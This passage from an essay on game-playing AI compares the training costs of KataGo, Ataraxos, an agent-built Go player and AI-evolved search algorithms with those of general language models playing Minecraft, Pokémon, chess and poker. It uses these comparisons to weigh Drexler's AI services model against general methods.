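Pluribus cost about $144 to train because it built on years of earlier work. Other groups have since matched or surpassed famous results in Go and Stratego at a small fraction of the original cost. Over the same period, AI systems have begun to do the engineering, by writing code, running experiments and adjusting settings. Repeating results more cheaply moves work from the per-game cost c to the shared cost F. Automation changes who does the remaining work, which matters more for the services model.

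### KataGo's cheaper training

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which took about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo overtook ELF after 1.4 GPU-years (19 days on about 27 GPUs), a 50-fold reduction in GPU time.

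One of Wu's techniques resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The value output learns from the results of games, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output learns from the search, so it benefits from long searches, which slow the games down. KataGo starts by running a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it trains only on the turns with a full search. An average turn uses 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations, so KataGo can play about 2.7 games with the simulations that one game would take if every turn had a full search.

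Wu measured the value of each technique in training runs of about two days that left one of them out.

| Technique | Wu's classification | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing full and quick searches | General | 1.37 times as long |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the failures from the training data | General | 1.25 times |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
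| Predicting the opponent's reply as well as the next move | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Calculated inputs, such as liberties and ladders, and small shortcuts at the end of a game | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

If these effects multiply, the general techniques made training about 3.6 times as fast and the Go-specific ones made it about 2.6 times as fast, for a combined speedup of 9.1 times. Wu suspects that several techniques help more in longer runs, and attributes some of the remaining difference to better software. By these figures, KataGo without any Go-specific techniques would still have needed only about a twentieth of ELF's computing.

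The line between general and Go-specific techniques is uncertain. When a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but a map of who owned each point does. Wu notes that the same idea should help whenever a result is made up of smaller parts that a network can predict separately. The ladder and liberty inputs are harder to reuse in other games. AlphaGo Zero had removed such inputs, and KataGo restored them because they saved time.

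The compute needed to reach a given level of play fell, but the total compute used to train the best player did not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, reports that KataGo's original training run took 513 GPU-days and that the training behind its later networks took more than 15,000.

### Other games on KataGo's code

Zhiyang Hang has adapted KataGo to dozens of other board games, including Hex, Gomoku (five in a row) and several newly invented ones. According to the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *katagomo*, to add a game, a developer starts from the most similar one and rewrites the rules in the program's code. The training code usually needs no changes. Hang estimates that matching the best existing programs probably costs less than $50 for almost any board game. That is a very low cost, though it presumably covers computing and not the programmer's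 time.

Hang's Reversi player is weaker than traditional programs, and another program is much better than Hang's at Chinese chess. Hang also limits the project to games without chance, because supporting randomness would take a massive amount of work. In the earlier sum, c is small within this class of games, but a new class still has a large k.

KataGo's efficiency gains in Go may not carry over fully even to chess, another board game without chance. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that computing may need to be divided differently to finish more long games in Go than to collect more searched positions in chess.

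### A superhuman Stratego player for under $8,000

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so methods that track every possibility, like ReBeL's, cannot work.

Julien Perolat and colleagues presented DeepMind's DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It reached third place on the Gravon website. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected it to do very well at a world championship. In a demonstration during the 2023 championship, it won 19 games and lost nine, losing to most of the top-ranked players it met.

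*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego player. In the main test, it played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week and four GPUs for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
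| Practice games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Against Niemeijer | Lost at the 2023 demonstration | 15 wins, four draws, one loss |

The estimate of DeepNash's cost depends partly on a team member's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos needed about one thirty-fourth as many practice games as DeepNash, which is firmer evidence that better algorithms, and not just cheaper chips, explain much of the difference in cost.

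Ataraxos learns by self-play without human games. It makes large changes to its policy early in training and smaller ones later. A separate training term, which weakens over time, keeps its choices varied. Without these controls, AI players of games with hidden information tend to cycle through strategies that counter one another, as AlphaStar's did under plain self-play.

After self-play, the team trained another network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network and plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, to estimate a value for every legal move. It then adjusts its original probabilities. Leaving out a small term that favours variety, the rule is:

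new probability ∝ p^0.91 × e^(value / 0.022)

Suppose the policy assigns moves A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the continuations give them values of 0.10 and 0.12. The search then raises B's probability to about 63%. Ataraxos still chooses between them at random, because a predictable player would reveal its pieces. The factor p^0.91 keeps the search close to what self-play learned. The search raised the player's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 with that factor, but lowered it to 1,733 without it.

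### What stayed specific to Stratego

The learning and search methods are general, as Sokota and colleagues describe them, but the finished system also contains a lot of work specific to Stratego. The team wrote a GPU simulator that can handle roughly ten million board updates per second and includes special code for two rules that stop players from chasing pieces forever. They gave the network 487 input planes, four times as many as AlphaZero used for chess. Many record facts that a Stratego player would track, such as which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others.

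Both Stratego systems also have separate parts for different phases of the game. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash's network had separate outputs for arranging the pieces, choosing a piece and moving it. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Sokota and colleagues chose this split because a single network would have had to learn two unrelated tasks.

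They then applied the same techniques to three more games:

- Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces each, took about 50 GPU-days. The player beat three former world champions.
- Hanabi, a cooperative card game, took about three days on a single GPU for each number of players, and set new records for two to five players.
- *Dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, took about nine GPU-days. The player beat the best earlier program.

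This is much better evidence of a general method than Stratego alone, because the games include opponents, partners and teams. As with AlphaZero, though, each game had its own trained player. People also adjusted many settings from game to game, such as the learning rate and search depth. For *dou dizhu*, they broke each play into a series of smaller choices.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result for an online real-time strategy game of armies and territory. The player was trained in seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned from wins and losses alone, without the human games that AlphaStar used or the detailed reward that OpenAI Five used. The result shows that a small team can now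 train a superhuman player for a real-time game with hidden information. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II or Dota 2, however, so the result doesn't show that those aids were unnecessary in 2019.

The Ataraxos team saved time by training only on moves that turned out much better or worse than the player expected. Straka and colleagues saved time in a similar way, training their Generals.io player only on moves that turned out much better. Both groups also wrote a very fast simulator for their game. The learning technique can be reused across games, but somebody has to write a simulator for each new one.

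The final Ataraxos training run cost $8,000, which would pay for two weeks of a researcher's work at, say, $16,000 a month. The match against Niemeijer cost $1,300 in fees and bonuses, about a sixth as much as the training run. When training costs this little, people's time becomes the main expense, so automating the engineering could now save much more on a project like this than cheaper chips could.

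### Rebuilding a Go player with coding agents

Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, used AI coding agents to build a strong Go player during a sabbatical. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026, he said that work that had taken DeepMind a whole research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. In *AutoGo*, the project's public code, Jang reports that the best player won 77% of its games against the latest stable version of KataGo. The notes don't give the amount of search on each side, which can change such a result considerably, but a player that wins most of its games against a recent KataGo is clearly very strong.

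Jang could leave out much of what the original AlphaGo had needed:

- The player doesn't use rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero had already dropped.
- The network receives two or three simple planes that mark black, white and empty points, instead of AlphaGo's 48.
- Jang suspects that some of KataGo's techniques matter less on current chips, which are much faster than the ones Wu used.
- A simple system that sends commands to each machine worked better than the specialised software for managing large computing jobs, and the coding agents found it easier to use.

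The choice of network architecture also mattered little. Jang tried hard but could not get transformers, the design behind language models, to outperform the older residual networks at Go on a small budget.

Jang advises builders to start from games played by human experts or an existing Go program, and to try learning from random play only once everything works. This is sensible engineering, but a project that starts from KataGo's games benefits from the thousands of GPU-days it took to produce them, and may not count that computing in its own total. Jang's code also includes a training loop that uses only self-play, so a project can do without such games if it uses more computing of its own.

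The coding agents mostly ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Jang described an experiment in words, including what the graph should show, and Claude wrote and ran the code and produced a report with possible explanations. Claude also tuned the system. Older tuning software only tries values for a fixed list of settings, whereas Claude could notice a problem in one layer of the network and rewrite the code to fix it. Claude supervised training step by step, which helped catch unstable runs early.

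Jang still had to decide what to investigate, because the models were poor at choosing the next experiment and at recognising when a line of research was unproductive. For example, Jang ran several experiments on one way of reusing old games before judging that it wasn't worth the effort. Claude could trace the cause of some faults in the computing setup only after Jang asked it the right question. Jang expected that newer models might overcome these weaknesses of early 2026 models, so this division of labour may not last.

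Some of Jang's decisions relied on knowledge of how Go programs fail. If programs always resign lost games early, the network trains on few finished positions and can lose its ability to evaluate them. The search then passes those bad evaluations back to earlier moves, and training makes the player worse. Jang suggests playing about 10% of games to the end to prevent this. An agent might discover the same solution, but in this project a person who already understood the problem could supply it.

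It is hard to say how much of the saving came from the agents. Jang credits AI coding, but also had published methods, KataGo's example and much faster chips. To measure the agents' contribution, a similar researcher would have to do the same project without them.

### Language models that write search algorithms

In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated more of the process for many games at once. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), they had a language model write the code for a search procedure shared by all games and a set of heuristics for each game. The heuristics are rules of thumb that suggest good moves and estimate who is winning. In games with hidden information, they also estimate what the player cannot see.

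The team used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that repeatedly asks a language model to edit programs, tests the results and keeps the ones that score well. The model was Gemini 3.5 Flash. The process works as follows:

1. For each game, a separate worker gives the model the current heuristics and asks for an improvement.
2. The worker checks that the new code doesn't look at hidden information. It then tests the heuristics in matches, both with a fixed standard search and without any search.
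3. Meanwhile, a coordinator asks the model to improve the shared search procedure.
4. The workers try each new search procedure with their own heuristics, and the coordinator combines the scores from all the games.
5. When the programs for a game have stopped improving against their current opponent, the best of them becomes the next opponent.

Separating the two kinds of program solves a problem of credit. A mediocre search can win with excellent heuristics, and a good search can lose with bad ones. The team therefore compared each new search with the standard one, using the same heuristics for both:

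score = (new result − standard result) / (best possible result − standard result)

If the best possible result in a game is 1, a search that raises the average from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.25, because it achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. Raising the average from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.5. This puts games with different difficulties and payoffs on the same scale.

The standard search used AlphaZero's scoring rule, and the evolved versions mostly refine this family of methods. The most consistent version explores more when more moves are legal. It multiplies the rule's constant c by 1 + 0.05 × ln(number of legal moves), which is about 1.15 for 20 moves and 1.29 for 361. It also explores 25% more when information is hidden. When the team tested the changes one at a time, no single change helped everywhere.

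### Results on more than 400 games

Li and colleagues developed the programs on 50 games, including board games, poker and games for several players. They compared the evolved search with 15 established search algorithms, which they had tuned on the same games. Every algorithm used the same heuristics or neural network in a given game, so the comparison tests only the search. The table gives averages over five separate runs of the whole process, with 50 milliseconds per move.

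| Test games | Number | Share where the evolved search ranked above AlphaZero's rule | Share where it ranked above the best-rated rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in development | 50 | 65% | 62% |
| Existing games kept out of development | 19 | 62% | 56% |
| New games generated by AI | 360 | 70% | 57% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 53% | 53% |

The new games matter most, because a language model's training data may include strategy for any well-known game. AI wrote the new games' rules and turned them into working software, so no person had to write even the simulator, although Li and colleagues selected and calibrated the games. The evolved search kept its advantage in these games, which is good evidence that the advantage did not come only from memorized tricks for familiar games. The advantage disappeared when neural networks supplied the judgments. In those games, the three-percentage-point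 difference between the evolved search and AlphaZero's rule, the best-rated rival, is well within the margin of error.

These shares measure how often one algorithm ranked above another, not its win rate in individual games. The search gave a consistent but fairly small improvement over algorithms that people had refined for years.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a perfect opponent could gain in three small bluffing games. In two simple forms of poker, the evolved search did better with 50 to 100 simulations than AlphaZero's rule did with 1,000. But the AI-written code for guessing hidden cards made the player easier to exploit. In Leduc poker, a perfect opponent's gain rose from 0.91 to 1.21. The code inferred cards from an opponent's actions, so an opponent who knew this could mislead it.

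The evolved, AI-built players did much worse against programs that people had specialised for one game. In ten classic board and card games, these specialised programs won nearly every match at medium and high settings. Against the programs' easiest settings, the AI-built players scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small nine-by-nine board, and at most 7% in chess.

Li and colleagues conclude that search can improve on the knowledge a player has but cannot replace knowledge that is missing. Stockfish and KataGo evaluate positions much better than a short program of rules of thumb does. The neural networks in this study did even worse than the AI-written heuristics, but they were small, so the results don't show that rules of thumb beat networks in general.

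### A general model as the developer

Drexler predicted that AI would take over development while its products stayed narrow, and the DeepMind system fits this prediction closely. The language model writes the parts that people used to design, and the finished player is ordinary compiled code that runs without the model, so development and operation are as separate as they were for AlphaZero. The products are also narrow, since the heuristics for Othello are useless for bridge.

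The developer fits Drexler's original AI services model less well, because a single general language model wrote the heuristics for every game and the search they share. Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, which might have meant a separate development tool for each family of games. The use of one general model supports Barnett's argument that foundation models move most of the cost into F.

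A general-purpose AI developer is still not necessarily a general agent. Gemini proposed edits when software prompted it, while people chose the 50 games, decided which parts of the search Gemini could change and designed the scoring. Claude had more freedom in Jang's project, where it could plan and run an experiment, but Jang decided which questions were worth investigating. The person's role is shrinking from writing code to setting goals and judging progress, much as Drexler described. If an AI system also made those decisions, including which games to master, much of the services model would no longer hold.

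The evidence for general methods is mixed. KataGo and Ataraxos both used more game-specific knowledge than AlphaZero because it saved computing, although supporters of general methods had expected such knowledge to disappear. In the DeepMind system, AI produced the game-specific knowledge. Heuristics that a model writes and tests can grow with the available computing, unlike the hand-built knowledge that Sutton objected to, so a program full of game-specific rules may now be compatible with the bitter lesson.

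The search procedure evolved from experience with 50 games also worked better in hundreds of unfamiliar ones, a kind of transfer that AlphaZero's separately trained players could not offer. But only the procedure transferred, so each new game still needed its own heuristics, and matching the best chess program would need far better ones. Jang's agents reached that level in Go by training a network, with a person directing the research on a single game.

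## General language models as game players

Jang and the DeepMind team used general language models to build players, which then played without the models. A general model can also play a game itself by reading a description of the position and answering with a move. If one model could play every game well this way, there would be little reason to build a separate player for each.

A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so somebody has to connect it to a game with software, called a harness, that lets it perceive the game, remember what has happened and act. A minimal harness passes on screenshots and button presses, while an elaborate one may add maps, route planning and advice. A strong result can therefore depend heavily on the harness as well as the model.

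### Four Gemini agents in Minecraft

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of Google DeepMind's general model killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They started in a randomly generated world and took 27 hours and 14 minutes. To reach the dragon, players have to make iron tools, open a portal to a second world, the Nether, collect the ingredients for twelve Eyes of Ender there, and use the eyes to find and open another portal. That portal leads to the End, the dragon's world, where ten crystals keep restoring its health.

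The researchers gave the agents:

- a standard Minecraft server on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands turned off
- Mineflayer, an open-source library for writing Minecraft bots, with a plugin that plans routes
- one paragraph about the game, which told them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules and to share the work as they chose
- DeepMind's general instructions for any environment, such as checking the result of each action and recording lessons in shared notes

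They did not supply a strategy, roles or ready-made Minecraft skills. DreamerV3, by contrast, had a hand-designed reward to guide it to diamonds.

Each agent wrote short programs rather than choosing individual steps or sword strokes. A program might walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron nearby, after which the agent read the resulting text and wrote the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, so the model was in effect writing a small, temporary player for each half-minute or so of the game.

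Before the win, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They also wrote 42 helper functions and kept them for reuse. One kept a player afloat, and another stopped code left running by programs that had timed out. One agent discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and warned the others, and a function with the fix appears in 655 programs across all four agents.

One agent worked out where the second portal was. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards it, so two throws from different places give two lines that cross near the portal. In map coordinates x and z, measured in metres, the first throw gave:

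x = 17.5 + 0.324t and z = −164.5 − 0.946t

Here t is the distance along the line. The second line crossed this one at a t of about 1,280, near the point (432, −1,376), 43 metres from the portal room. The agent wrote the code that tracked the eye's flight and calculated the crossing point.

The agents died 605 times, and the fight in the End took nearly 14 hours. It took until about 21 hours into the run for one agent to point out that the crystals were healing the dragon and work out how to reach them by climbing on stacked dirt. Faldor and colleagues note that Gemini's training data covered Minecraft extensively. Guides to the game routinely explain the crystals, so the main difficulty seems to have been applying this knowledge at the right moment.

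The run's tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost about $520 at an introductory price of half the standard rate.

The Minecraft run partly meets the earlier test for evidence against the services model, which required expert play at an unfamiliar game that nobody had built a player for. Nobody trained a Minecraft player, and the agents did some of the development themselves by making their own tools as they played. But the game was familiar, and the agents were far from expert. People typically take about 45 hours to finish it, while the record for a random world is under seven minutes. Faldor and colleagues also describe only one run, their first attempt, which doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.

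The interface, Mineflayer, also made the task easier because it shows a program things a human player can't see, such as blocks behind solid rock. Other developers had already written it for Minecraft bots, just as another group had written the Atari package that MuZero used. The interface was per-game work, but DeepMind didn't have to do it.

Systems from two other projects killed the dragon in 2026 with more help. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. The other combined a planner with a model that selects actions, and played a fixed world on Peaceful, the easiest setting. Because the difficulty settings differed, it is hard to say how much the extra help mattered.

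### Pokémon with and without help

The effect of a harness is easier to see in Pokémon, where several versions of Claude have played with different amounts of help. In these role-playing games, the player explores a region, trains creatures and fights battles. The games wait for each input, so a slow model has time to choose its next action.

| Player and game | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Pokémon Blue (2025) | An elaborate harness | Finished |
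| Claude, Pokémon Red | A harness that changed often | Finished after more than a year of attempts with successive models |
| Earlier Claude models, Pokémon FireRed | Additional tools | Struggled |
| Claude Fable 5, Pokémon FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

*On getting unstuck* attributes Claude's eventual success in Pokémon Red to gradual improvement in several abilities, including memory and spatial reasoning, and partly to tools, such as a way to save a screenshot for later. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes a harness change that let Claude run away from random battles in fewer steps, which left more room in its limited working memory. The runs are too long and expensive to repeat with every combination of model and harness, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

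The FireRed result is clearer because the model improved with less help. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game state.

Hu confirmed the result in *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, but argued that Fable 5 relied on knowledge that was not on the screen. For example, Hu reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that the model wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. Hu attributes half of Fable 5's smooth play to memorized walkthroughs. That share is a rough judgment, but the early mention of the parcel is good evidence that the walkthroughs helped.

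In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu then removed more of the instructions, deleting the advice on how many times to press a button and replacing the rules for keeping notes with a blank page. Fable 5 wrote its own manual and played faster than it had in FireRed. The games differ, so the prompt may not be why it played faster, but the model didn't need the deleted advice.

A model's training can therefore provide knowledge that engineers once put into a harness. In the earlier sum, this moves effort from c to F, but only for games that people have written a lot about. For a new game, the model has to discover such facts by playing, or somebody has to supply them.

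A specialised player can also do most of the playing while a general model assists. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes Jev, which is not a language model and picks from a list of choices. Jev finished the game in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it through dead ends.

Finishing Pokémon is also different from beating strong opponents at it. Grabner (2026) reports in *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment* that specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning still outplay general language models in competitive battles.

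### Chess ratings for general models

Chess allows a more precise comparison with specialists. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) at Princeton had several language models play 32 games each against a set of chess programs, and estimated ratings on the scale used by the website Lichess. The Stockfish limits in the table are the maximum number of positions it could examine before each move.

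| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions | 2,838 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2,730 |
| QUEEN, the Princeton model | 2,697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions | 2,597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions | 2,085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played about as well as Stockfish limited to 100 positions per move. At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against the median grandmaster. The estimates are rough because each rests on only 32 games, and they don't cover Gemini 4. Still, the gap to an unrestricted engine is very large. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3,652 in April, although that rating comes from a list for computer programs and is not directly comparable.

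QUEEN is much stronger than the general models, but it is not a general player. It connects a small language model to a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. An early version without this network was rated 514 instead of 1,782. The Princeton team added special symbols for every square and piece, then trained the model on questions about how pieces move. Over seven further rounds, QUEEN learned from its own analysis of the positions that followed its candidate moves, and the team used Stockfish to filter out mistakes. The team did this much per-game engineering to produce a strong player that could also explain its moves.

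### Poker and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a conversation game about hidden identities. The models received each situation as text and had no outside tools. The lack of tools matters because a model with access to Stockfish could play superhuman chess by passing on Stockfish's moves. The report came out in September 2026, but the models date from February or earlier, so the results don't show what the newest models can do.

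In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. They played every deal twice, with the seats and cards swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. This doesn't show that it is better than Pluribus, which won at a far lower rate against professionals, because GPT-5.2's opponents were other language models, some of them very weak. GPT-5 mini lost about 95 big blinds per 100 hands. It would have lost at most 75 by folding every hand, because players alternate between posting half a big blind and a whole one.

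The models ranked very differently from game to game. In chess, Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5.2 came fourth. In poker, Gemini 3 Pro folded too often and lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands. A model that can play every game is therefore not equally good at all of them, and a user would still have to test it on the game in question.

Game Arena's first three games include neither Diplomacy nor Go. Werewolf is the closest of the three to Diplomacy, since players must persuade and deceive one another. The Werewolf models needed only instructions, a record of events, and software that ran the game and filtered bad language, whereas Cicero needed specially collected human games and trained message filters. That is far less per-game work, but only language models played, so the results don't show whether any of them could play as well against people as Cicero did.

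For each game, people still had to write software to enforce the rules and a prompt to explain the task. Professional poker players helped write the poker prompt, which includes instructions to play a game-theoretically optimal strategy unless the models see a weakness to exploit.

In chess, the harness did not list the legal moves, and a model lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 often needed more than ten. An ordinary chess engine avoids this problem because programmers built the rules into it.

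### The cost of a move

Playing a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15. At 40 moves per game, $15 is about 38 cents per move. Fable 5's 2,000 decisions in Pokémon Sapphire cost $93.87, or about 4.7 cents each. The Minecraft run cost about 19 cents per program.

A specialised chess program costs far less to run. At the cloud price that Brown and Sandholm used for Pluribus, ten seconds on one processor core costs about 0.003 cents, and Stockfish can examine 3,000 positions in much less time. A move from GPT-5.6 Sol therefore costs roughly 12,000 times as much as ten seconds of Stockfish, and the move is much weaker.

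The specialist also has to be built, so the general model can still be cheaper for a few games. The number of games at which the costs are equal is:

n = B / (g − s)

B is the cost of building the specialist, g is the general model's cost per game, and s is the specialist's cost per game. With g at $15 and s close to zero, a board-game player that costs $50 to train, the upper end of Hang's estimate for adapting KataGo, pays for itself by the fourth game. If a month of a developer's time adds $16,000, it takes about 1,070 games. Ataraxos, which cost $8,000 to train, would take about 530 games, excluding labour. Cheaper general models would raise all these numbers, but the comparison favours general models because it assumes that they play as well as the specialists.

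The general model has a clear advantage on a task that only needs to be done once. Training a Minecraft player for a single attempt at the dragon would have made little sense. Scientific American reports that DreamerV3 needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, which is only an early part of the game.

### Why a small player may still be the better product

Specialised players are also faster. Fable 5 took about 13 seconds per decision in Pokémon Sapphire, whereas AlphaStar observed StarCraft every 370 milliseconds on average. In Minecraft, each player's programs ran only about 40% of the time, because the model spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The Minecraft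 agents avoided having to interpret images or react in real time by reading the game as text and acting through programs.

Consistency also matters because one bad move can lose a game. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. On 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN avoided mistakes 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.0%. At those rates, if mistakes were independent, QUEEN would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 31% of games (0.971⁴⁰) and Gemini in about 1%.

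Small size is useful to customers too. QUEEN has about a thousandth the parameters of the leading general models, and the Leela network inside it has 240 million parameters. KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte. A player this small can run on a personal computer without an internet connection, and its owner can keep using the same tested version for years.

A general model can also discuss a game in plain language. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations of chess positions for their use of chess concepts, giving QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. A model that grades itself may be biased, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. A chess teacher might therefore use a general model for the conversation and a small engine to check the moves.

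General models can build players, as in Jang's Go project and the AI-written search algorithms, which lowers B in the formula and makes specialists more attractive. A customer could pay once for a general model to build a small player, then run it for millions of games. This works best when the rules stay the same. In a game that changes regularly, like Dota 2, a general model could read the notes for each update and adjust its play immediately, while a specialist might need new training.

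## What game systems can show about AI development in general

Drexler's model covers all AI development, and games are a small and unusual part of it. Anyone who uses game systems as evidence about the rest has to account for how laboratories chose their games and reported their work, and for how games differ from ordinary jobs.

### Counting the work

Outsiders who want to know how much labour a system took usually have little more than the author list. The OpenAI Five paper (Berner et al.) lists its 25 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did most of the work. The list also leaves out what people at Valve contributed.

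A small team can be just as misleading. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits the result to three people working for two months. That is about six person-months of labour, but they started from models and training methods that many others at OpenAI had built. In the earlier sum, the six person-months count towards c, and nearly all the other work counts towards F.

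First attempts also take more time and computing than repeats. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, but the run took ten months because the team kept restarting it or going back to earlier versions. Many attempts at "surgery", which meant changing the model or environment partway through training, failed. Berner and colleagues add that they settled many design choices, some of them major, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests, because thorough experiments were too expensive. So nobody knows how much of the Dota-specific engineering was necessary.

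Years of work can also go into the wrong approach. On the podcast No Priors, Noam Brown said that in three years of doctoral research he had made his poker programs about 100 times as large. He then calculated that adding search would improve them as much as making them 100,000 times as large. Much of that work was done before researchers found a good method, and building a strong poker program may require far less.

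Repeats have the opposite bias, because the developers already know that the goal is reachable and which ideas work. OpenAI's two-month Rerun is the better guide to how long it takes to develop a service that closely resembles an existing one, and the original ten-month project is more useful for estimating one unlike any before it.

### Why famous projects keep looking expensive

Laboratories chose many of these games because their current methods could not play them. Brown recalled that after AlphaGo, people asked what AI still couldn't do, and the obvious answer was hidden information, so poker became a popular problem. When his team was looking for its next game in 2019, people suggested Hanabi, Werewolf and Settlers of Catan. Brown thought Catan was too easy because a team of five could master it in a year. His team wanted a game that would require fundamentally new techniques, so it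 chose Diplomacy, the hardest one it could think of.

Suppose, for example, that there are 20 games, each of which takes 40 months of skilled work with the initial tools. Each major project masters one game and produces tools that cut the work to one month for that game and four similar ones. Building players for all 20 games with the latest tools would take 800 months before the first project, 605 after it, and then 410, 215 and 20 after the next three. But a laboratory that always picks a game its tools can't handle will spend 40 months on each of its four projects. Someone who looked only at those projects would conclude that the work per game never falls.

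Two of the games people suggested in 2019 show how much the labour and computing needed can fall after researchers on the famous projects have moved on. The Ataraxos team trained its Hanabi players on a single GPU, and general language models can now play Werewolf from written instructions, though perhaps not as well as people. But Brown's estimate for Catan comes to 60 months of labour, so even a game he considered too easy would have taken a lot of work at the time.

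Supporters of general methods choose their games too. DeepMind first demonstrated AlphaZero on three board games that suited it, and Hang's adaptations of KataGo leave out games of chance. A fixed set such as the 57 Atari games limits this selection bias because researchers have to report their failures as well. The best evidence on how much engineering each game needs would come from choosing a list of games in advance and retrying them every few years with current tools.

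### A score, a simulator and an end

The games in this record have a clear measure of success, can run as software any number of times, and nearly always come to a definite end. These features help general methods, because training can use the score without a person judging each attempt, and mistakes in a simulator do almost no harm. A hospital can't treat the same patient a million times, and a business may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. A method that needs little new work for each game might need much more for each task in a hospital or business, mainly to create a substitute for the score and the simulator. Cicero's team had this problem even in a game, where it needed classifiers and human experts to judge messages that no rule could score.

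Some valuable work can be scored automatically, as a game can. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around January 2026, Drexler compares writing software together with a proof that it works to playing Go, since the proof either passes the check or fails. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Brown explaining that Olympiad proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. According to Brown, OpenAI had developed new techniques that made language models much better at tasks with hard-to-verify results. The lack of an automatic score is therefore less of an obstacle to general methods than it was when AlphaZero appeared.

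Games also make AI products look naturally bounded, which favours the services model. The rules end a chess game at checkmate, so nobody at DeepMind had to decide when AlphaZero should stop. Someone who asks an AI system to run a shop has to set its budget, deadline and limits on its actions, and may prefer to leave some of these open. Game systems provide almost no evidence about how often people would set such limits.

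### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an observation should change a belief. What matters is how likely each reading made the observation:

new odds = old odds × (probability on the services reading / probability on the general-methods reading)

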